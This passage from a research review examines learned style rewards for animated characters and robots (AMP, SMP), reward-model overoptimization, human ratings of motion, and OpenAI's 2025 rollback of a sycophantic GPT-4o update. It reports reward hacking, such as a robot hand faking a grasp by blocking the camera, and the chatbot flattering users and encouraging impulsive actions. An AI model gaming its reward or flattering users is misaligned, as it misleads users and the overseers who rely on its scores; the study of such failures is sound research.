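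SMP most likely does better because its reward covers motion unlike the recordings. Its network trains on noisy versions of every recorded motion, so it has some basis for scoring motion that no recording contains. Tests of different noise levels only partly support this explanation. Using three noisier levels raised the cartwheel error from 4.3 to 17.2 centimetres, presumably because they hid too much detail, while three less noisy levels did almost as well as the standard set. But each test used a single clip, where policies have less need to explore. Huang and colleagues got poor results with a simpler frozen diffusion reward, which shows that training on recordings alone does not guarantee good coverage.

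SMP also starts each attempt from a pose generated by its diffusion model, so the policy spends much of its early training near recorded motion. These poses worked about as well as poses from real recordings and better than a fixed pose with outstretched arms. AMP usually starts from recorded poses, so the choice of starting pose does not explain why SMP beat the frozen discriminator.

Mu and colleagues' recordings of hands touching objects were imprecise, so for carrying a box they also capped the SMP reward at the current task reward or 0.3, whichever was larger. Once the SMP reward reached this cap, imitating the recordings more closely earned nothing extra until the character made progress with the box.

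SMP policies still tend to settle on a few of the available behaviours, particularly with large datasets. A fixed reward probably makes this harder to avoid. If it scores two gaits equally and one is even slightly better for the task, the policy earns more reward by abandoning the other. An ideal AMP discriminator would counteract this by raising the neglected gait's reward. SMP was also unreliable on the "Skip" style. Its policies reached their targets, but their accuracy was 0.646, compared with 0.985 for AMP.

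### Tests by other researchers

Mo and colleagues compared SMP with AMP on five tasks, using AMP's locomotion recordings. SMP had the higher task return on four, including steering (496 against 299), but AMP did better at reaching a target (408 against 376). On dodging a ball, SMP scored 447 and AMP scored 424, a much smaller gap than in Mu and colleagues' experiment. The balls were slower, at 12 to 15 metres per second instead of 20 to 25, so AMP's earlier failure may have depended on the difficulty of the task.

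Mo and colleagues also applied their method of favouring relevant recordings to SMP. The diffusion model stays frozen, but a small added network, the adapter, keeps learning from the reweighted recordings and corrects the model's predictions. A penalty keeps the corrections small. This raised SMP's return on all five tasks, by 8 to 61 points.

AMP gained more from the same idea, and the extended AMP beat the extended SMP at reaching a target and following a path. On dribbling a ball, SMP's lead shrank from 139 points to 10. Much of SMP's original advantage may therefore have come from handling irrelevant recordings better rather than from resisting exploitation. Mo and colleagues measured only task performance, so they did not test whether SMP's motion stayed natural.

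SMP did much worse in a test on robot arms. In *EXPERTGEN*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on 1,000 scripted demonstrations of each of eight tabletop tasks. They adapted SMP to score sequences of arm commands, and the only task reward was 1 for success. SMP opened a drawer in 99.9% of attempts but succeeded at most 2.1% of the time on each of the other seven tasks. It never succeeded at lifting a banana, while directly imitating the demonstrations worked 69.8% of the time.

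These success rates do not show why SMP failed. The policies may have earned a high SMP reward with familiar but useless commands, or they may have found the success reward too rarely to learn from it. Training on the success reward alone also failed on nearly every task, including the drawer. SMP's reward therefore helped with the drawer but was not enough for the other tasks, at least in this adaptation by the developers of a competing method.

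That method, ExpertGen, uses the same kind of diffusion model to restrict the actions themselves. The diffusion model turns random noise into a sequence of arm commands. Reinforcement learning leaves the model frozen and learns only which noise to give it, so the arm receives only commands that the model can generate. ExpertGen lifted the banana in 99.8% of attempts and put an object in a closed drawer in 80.7%, compared with 0.5% for plain imitation.

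Xu and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between the trained policy's commands and the original model's, which is roughly how far one set of commands must move to match the other. For the banana, ExpertGen's distance was 0.08, compared with 0.23 for a method that adds small corrections to the original commands. For the closed drawer, ExpertGen's distance was the larger (0.39 against 0.24). ExpertGen therefore restricts the kind of command the policy can give more than it restricts how far the commands move from the original model's. The reward was true task success, so the experiment cannot show whether this restriction would prevent exploitation of a learned reward.

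### A fixed discriminator with a limit on movement

A frozen discriminator can in theory lead to a perfect match with the data if a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

In the earlier example with replies A and B, the data contain A 80% of the time and the starting model produces it 20% of the time, so the ideal rewards are log 4 for A and log 0.25 for B. With β = 1, the relative weights are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for A and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for B, so the best policy matches the data exactly.

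The result depends on the penalty strength, β. With no penalty, the best policy produces only A. With β = 0.5, it produces A about 98% of the time, and with β = 2, it does so 50% of the time. An updated discriminator would reduce A's reward as A became more common, so it would not need a penalty of exactly the right strength.

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, applied a fixed learned reward to image generators. They trained a discriminator once to distinguish real images from the starting model's images, then used its score as the reward, with a KL penalty. The discriminator receives features from a separate, frozen image network instead of pixels, which makes it harder for the discriminator to rely on meaningless details. It also means that training corrects only the differences those features capture.

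The method reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance of a generator called SiT from 9.38 to 2.62. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The new images also scored higher on human-preference reward models not used in training, which is evidence that the generator had not merely learned to exploit its discriminator's flaws. When Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained the improved generator further on a preference reward, it reached a better balance between preference score and image fidelity, with less excessive colour and brightness.

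The method suits a generator that can already produce reasonable images, but it would work poorly for AMP because a discriminator trained only once, on an untrained policy's movements, would learn little about how good walking differs from bad.

### Making reward models harder to exploit

Language-model researchers have tried to protect fixed reward models by using several at once. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Gao and colleagues' in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained reward models from different random starting points and rewarded a reply with the lowest of their scores, or with the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models score a reply 3, 2.8 and −1, the average is 1.6 but the lowest score is −1, so one low score is enough to remove the incentive to produce that reply. These methods nearly eliminated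 overoptimization with best-of-n sampling. With reinforcement learning, they worked best alongside a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members often made the same errors. Models pretrained separately made better ensembles than models that differed only in their final training, presumably because they shared fewer errors.

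*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues in 2025, describes a more direct approach in which an attacking policy learns to write poor, unusual replies that a reward model nevertheless scores highly. The reward model then trains on these replies as bad examples. Language models trained on the improved reward were more stable and less prone to reward hacking. The procedure resembles AMP's updates but takes place before the main policy trains, so it can prepare the reward model only for weaknesses the attacking policy has found.

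### Whether training ran long enough

Overoptimization may appear only after long training, so a short run is weak evidence that a fixed reward withstands optimization. NEAR's policies trained on 60 to 100 million steps of simulation, or about 900 to 1,500 rounds of policy updates. One of SMP's high-knees policies trained on 600 million steps, or about 18,000 rounds. The original AMP policies trained for 24,000 to 73,000 rounds, though their rounds were smaller.

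SMP's success is more convincing because its runs were long enough for the frozen discriminator to fail under comparable conditions. NEAR has no such comparison. It also measured pose error and smoothness on the 20 attempts with the highest learned reward, out of several thousand, so these results may not describe typical behaviour.

SMP's style accuracy was measured only on finished policies, so it cannot show whether accuracy had peaked earlier or would have fallen with ten times as much training. The classifier was also trained on the same recordings as SMP, so the two may share errors, and the classifier might accept an exaggerated zombie walk as readily as a natural one.

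A proper test would be easier with SMP than with AMP, because SMP's prediction error, before it is divided by the running mean, has a fixed meaning throughout training. Researchers could plot that error against viewers' ratings of the motion over a very long run. If the error kept falling while the ratings got worse, SMP would have the same problem as a frozen language reward model.

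## Evidence from human ratings and from systems in use

Style rewards are meant to make movement look natural to people, so human ratings are the most direct check on them. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of ratings, but mostly for programs that generate animation from a text prompt or action label, not for policies trained with AMP. Deployed robots and chatbots provide a rougher check, since engineers and users notice faults that the training scores did not reflect.

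### Do people prefer motion that resembles recordings?

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) introduces MotionCritic, a network trained on people's judgments of motion. Two existing generators produced 73,040 2.5-second clips. Ten annotators compared the clips in groups of four, usually picking the most natural one, which yielded 52,563 preference pairs.

To test consistency, all ten annotators answered the same 312 questions. Any two of them agreed about 90% of the time, and all ten gave the same answer to 82% of the questions. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, who compared written replies, agreed 73% of the time. People may agree more about movement than about text, but the instructions probably helped too. They included video examples of faults to reject, such as jerky motion, impossible poses and drifting instead of walking. The figures therefore don't show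 whether people would agree as well on which of two competent walks looks more natural.

MotionCritic learned from the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so it is a reward model for motion. On 5,823 pairs that it had not trained on, its developers compared it with older automatic scores:

| Score | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.1% |
| Contact between the body and the ground | 71.8% |
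| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 65.5% |
| Distance of the joints from a recording of the same action | 62.7% |
| Feet passing through the floor | 53.6% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Distance from a recording does only a little better than guessing. It is a harsh test of resemblance, because a good throw may differ a lot from one particular recorded throw. A discriminator instead compares motion with a whole dataset. The closest standard score is a motion version of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of clips.

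FID did not match human judgment either. MotionCritic's developers sorted 1,190 recorded clips from the HumanAct12 dataset into five groups by MotionCritic score. Five new volunteers compared clips from different groups, and their preferences followed the MotionCritic order but not FID. The lowest-scoring group contained faulty recordings.

The developers also paired 120 HumanAct12 recordings with clips from a generator trained on that dataset. Viewers preferred the generated clip in 62.5% of pairs and the recording in 15.8%, and saw little difference in the rest. A discriminator trained on these recordings would therefore reward some motion that people like less than an imperfect imitation of it. But this finding concerns one poor dataset. Recordings from AMASS, another motion-capture collection, had a higher average MotionCritic score than the HumanAct12 recordings or the generated clips.

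Some of the lowest-scoring AMASS clips were natural movements that seemed to defy gravity because the recording left out an object the person was using. These recordings captured the movement correctly, so the low scores, which came from a measure fitted to human judgment, were misleading. Resemblance to recordings is therefore a reasonable proxy for natural movement only if the recordings are clean and include whatever a viewer needs to make sense of them.

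### What happened when a generator trained on the ratings

MotionCritic's developers then used their network as a reward. They took a generator that had already trained for 350,000 steps and gave it 800 more, alternating its ordinary training with updates that raised the MotionCritic score. Volunteers who had not helped to build the dataset compared clips from five stages of this training, and their ratings improved throughout. Other measures were less favourable towards the end:

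| Extra training steps | MotionCritic score | FID (lower is better) | Clips recognizable as the requested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% |

The volunteers could not have noticed the fall in the last column, because the study hid the prompts from them. A smooth walk looks natural even if the prompt asked for a throw. Whether this run counts as overoptimization therefore depends on what the gold reward measures. The gold reward rose with the learned reward if it measures only how natural the clips look, but it may have peaked around step 600 if it also measures whether they show the requested action.

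MotionCritic's developers describe a clearer failure in runs without a cap on the score. The generator learned to get inflated scores on a few motions, which raised the average score while overall performance got worse. To prevent this, the developers stopped rewarding increases above 12, roughly the highest score among recorded motions. This reward, fitted to human preferences, needed the same kind of limit as AMP's original reward, which stops rising once a motion scores as well as a recorded one. The developers do not give a curve for the uncapped runs, so it is hard to tell how quickly the problem appeared. They also warn against using MotionCritic both to train a generator and to evaluate it.

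*MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes text-to-motion generators on both kinds of learned reward at once, using a preference score and an "authenticity" score. The preference score agrees with people on about 86% of test pairs. The authenticity score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish real motion from generated motion, so it resembles a frozen discriminator. Each score has a weight of 0.002, compared with 1 for matching the text and 1 for staying close to the original training data.

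During fine-tuning, the preference score rose steadily while the authenticity score stayed flat. Human preference and resemblance to real motion may be partly separate qualities, but the classifier may also have accepted generated motion too readily to register a change. It had 91.8% accuracy, 91.4% precision and 99.7% recall. If real motion is the positive class, as in the training labels, these figures imply that about 85% of the test clips were real and that the classifier labeled roughly half of the generated ones as real.

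It is unclear whether anyone has checked a motion discriminator's score against human ratings after a policy has been trained to raise it. Peng and colleagues used pose errors to evaluate AMP, and Mu and colleagues used a style classifier to evaluate their frozen discriminator. The MotionCritic experiments include human ratings during optimization, but their reward came from preferences rather than a motion discriminator.

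### Comparing scores with viewers clip by clip

Such a test would have to compare the score with people's ratings of individual movements. *HumanScore* (2026), which rates human motion in generated videos by biomechanical measures, reports a rank correlation close to 1 between its ranking of video models and a ranking based on about 1,200 human responses. Both rankings are averaged over many clips, so the score could rank the models correctly while misjudging many individual clips. But reinforcement learning rewards a policy for its individual movements.

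Agreement on single clips can be much weaker. In *PhyMotion* (2026), annotators compared two videos side by side and judged which had the more natural motion. The motion score from VideoAlign, an existing automatic evaluator, had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with their judgments. The two studies used different scores and videos, so their results do not contradict each other.

A score can even be higher for results that people like less. *Seamless Interaction* (2025) compared two automatic measures with viewers' preferences for generated faces in conversation. The measure of how well the face is synchronized with speech fell as preference rose, while the other measure rose with preference. Training on the synchronization score alone might well produce faces that people like less.

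*The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* (2025) collects human ratings in a way that could also be used to test discriminators. Five models each generate a clip for every prompt, and annotators compare all ten pairs of clips for how well they match the prompt. They also rate each clip from 0 to 2 for faults such as jitter and sinking into the ground. Using clips from five stages of one AMP policy instead would show whether human ratings track the style reward, provided that one frozen copy of the discriminator scored all five stages.

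### When human judgment is the flawed proxy

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using only about 900 human comparisons. This is the best-known case of a reward learned from people's comparisons working well. According to OpenAI's post about the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip. The formula worked, but the flip was much less elegant.

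On eight standard simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons came close to policies trained on the true reward. On the four-legged walker task, human comparisons worked better than comparisons generated from the true reward. The researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help.

Christiano and colleagues also tested reward learning with all the comparisons taken from the start of training. The labels came from the true reward, so they contained no human error, but the learned reward still captured only part of the goal because it had no examples of what the policy would do later. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

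New labels do not help if the people who provide them make the same mistake every time. For example, OpenAI describes a robot hand that learned only to appear to grasp an object, by moving between it and the camera. Evaluators approved of what they saw, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

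A discriminator that lacks an important input feature fails in much the same way, and human evaluators can lack the same information. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robotics tasks because people cannot see torque in a video, and AMP's discriminator does not receive torque either.

People also misjudge whether a movement is physically possible. In *PP-Motion*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) show a generated motion that looks realistic but makes a simulated body fall over, and one that looks odd but is physically feasible. They measured feasibility by training a simulated character to follow each clip in the MotionCritic dataset as closely as physics allowed, and treated a clip as less feasible the further the character had to depart from it. On the main part of the dataset, the character's joints were on average about 3 centimetres from their positions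 in the original clip.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a scoring network on both these distances and the human preferences. It predicted people's choices better than a network trained on the preferences alone. Physical feasibility and human judgment therefore overlap a good deal, and a measurement that doesn't come from human ratings can improve a model of human judgment. AMP gets some of this benefit automatically because its policies move a body in a physics simulator. But the simulator may be inaccurate, and a real robot will expose errors that neither a viewer nor a discriminator could detect.

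### A robot dog outside the simulator

Escontrela and colleagues tested a style reward on a real four-legged robot, the A1. They trained their policy for 4 billion simulated steps, which took 16 hours on one graphics processor. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35, which gave style more weight than in the original AMP experiments.

In simulation, its advantage in energy use over the policy with the 13-term hand-written reward held at all four speeds:

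| Commanded speed (metres per second) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed reached: learned style reward** | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| **Speed reached: hand-written reward** | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| **Cost of transport: learned style reward** | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| **Cost of transport: hand-written reward** | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

Both policies missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.06 metres per second. The policy trained with the style reward was always slightly slow, and the other was always slightly fast. The style reward lowered the cost of transport by 21% to 32%, even though it did not measure energy. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy learned efficient habits from the recorded German Shepherd, whose gaits evolved over a long time.

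The comparison covers only one hand-written reward, and a heavier torque penalty might have reduced energy use. But it shows that a few seconds of recordings can replace more than a dozen hand-tuned terms without losing accuracy.

The policy also worked on the real robot. It followed changing speed commands, took sharp turns, and switched from a pace to a canter when the command rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. This success was partly due to other parts of the training, which varied the ground's friction, the robot's mass and the strength of its motors, and disturbed the robot at random. Escontrela and colleagues did not test a policy on the robot that was trained with the style reward but without these variations, so the hardware results cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the variations.

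The energy figures and the successful transfer show that the policy had not learned to exploit the simulator in a way that would break a robot. No viewers rated the robot's movement, so these results do not show how natural its gait looked.

### Humanoids and the weight of style

In *Learning to Walk in Costume*, Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they tuned a style reward for a real humanoid. Their robot, Cosmo, is a film character whose head makes up 16% of its 25-kilogram mass and whose decorative shells restrict its movement. It has no cameras to help it balance.

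The researchers trained policies with four different style weights and scored them in simulation. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.9 lowered the safety score, which rewards careful foot placement, from 0.720 to 0.679, and the task score from 0.754 to 0.742. They report that higher weights made the motion more human-like. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each safety score varied by about 0.11, far more than the 0.041 drop in safety.

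The researchers measured human likeness with a discriminator, which is the kind of learned score whose reliability is in question. They used one fixed discriminator for all the policies to make the comparison fair. Its loss moved closer to zero, which they treat as better, as the style weight rose from 0.4 to 0.7, then moved slightly away at 0.9. Without viewers' ratings, nobody can tell whether the policies with more weight on style looked better or only satisfied a discriminator better.

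Cosmo still needed hand-written reward terms alongside its style reward. When the researchers removed the reward for foot height or the term that discourages stumbling, the robot stepped faster and hit the ground hard enough to risk damage. Changing the weights of the hand-written terms mattered more than changing the style weight. A version with less emphasis on safety moved more smoothly, but its safety score fell from 0.693 to 0.567.

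The choice of recordings caused other problems. Human motion capture alone was not enough for safe walking, so the researchers added clips of Cosmo walking under an older, hand-designed controller. Without those clips, the policy took rapid, ineffective steps and barely lifted its feet. Without a clip of Cosmo standing still, the robot nearly jumped when it started to walk. The adapted human clips also did not account for the wide shells on Cosmo's feet. In some clips the shells passed through each other, and a discriminator would treat those impossible poses as good examples.

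These failures have more to do with missing or unsuitable data and the balance between rewards than with a policy getting high scores for bad motion. The final policy walked on flat ground at about 0.5 to 0.7 metres per second, with swinging shoulders and small head movements like those in the recordings.

Developers of newer humanoids often divide the style reward into parts or change its influence during training. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for getting up after a fall and another for walking and running. The second also receives the commanded speed, so it can favor walking at low speeds and running at high ones. The task reward still has hand-written terms for posture, smoothness, energy use and falls. *Humanoid Dodgeball* switches between four discriminators depending on the direction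 in which the robot needs to escape, and *DAMP* (2026) adjusts the balance between task and style as training proceeds. All three designs are consistent with Mo and colleagues' argument that a single discriminator with a fixed weight tends to reward the wrong style for the situation.

Reports from real robots are a biased sample, however. Researchers choose which policies are safe enough to run on hardware, so the worst ones, such as Escontrela and colleagues' leg-vibrating policy, are run only in simulation. Hardware tests are also often demonstrations. Lee and colleagues show their method and AMP side by side on a Unitree G1 humanoid while someone pushes the robot, but they describe this as a qualitative check and take their measurements in simulation. A lack of reported exploitation on real robots is therefore weak evidence that exploitation is rare.

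### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented failure of a deployed system trained on human approval involves a chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version became noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

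OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

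OpenAI did not catch the model's sycophancy before release. Automated evaluations gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because of the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

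The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked at the time, so a model that learned to please people would do well on both. Gao and colleagues' gold models can share errors with their proxies in the same way. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard, even though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

The episode resembles reward-model overoptimization, but OpenAI's account does not establish it in the strict sense, because it does not include a plot of a learned reward against an independent measure or the length of training on the new signal. The problem may have come partly from how the rewards were weighted, as when AMP's task reward outweighs a style reward that is working correctly. The update also included newer data and changes to how the model uses its memory of past conversations. OpenAI says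 that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Separating the causes would require retraining the model with one change removed at a time.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and spent the next two days watching how people used it. On Sunday night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

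The public has such a full account partly because millions of people could see the fault. A company that catches a similar problem before release has less reason to disclose it, so known incidents do not show how often learned rewards fail in training or how often other safeguards catch the failure.
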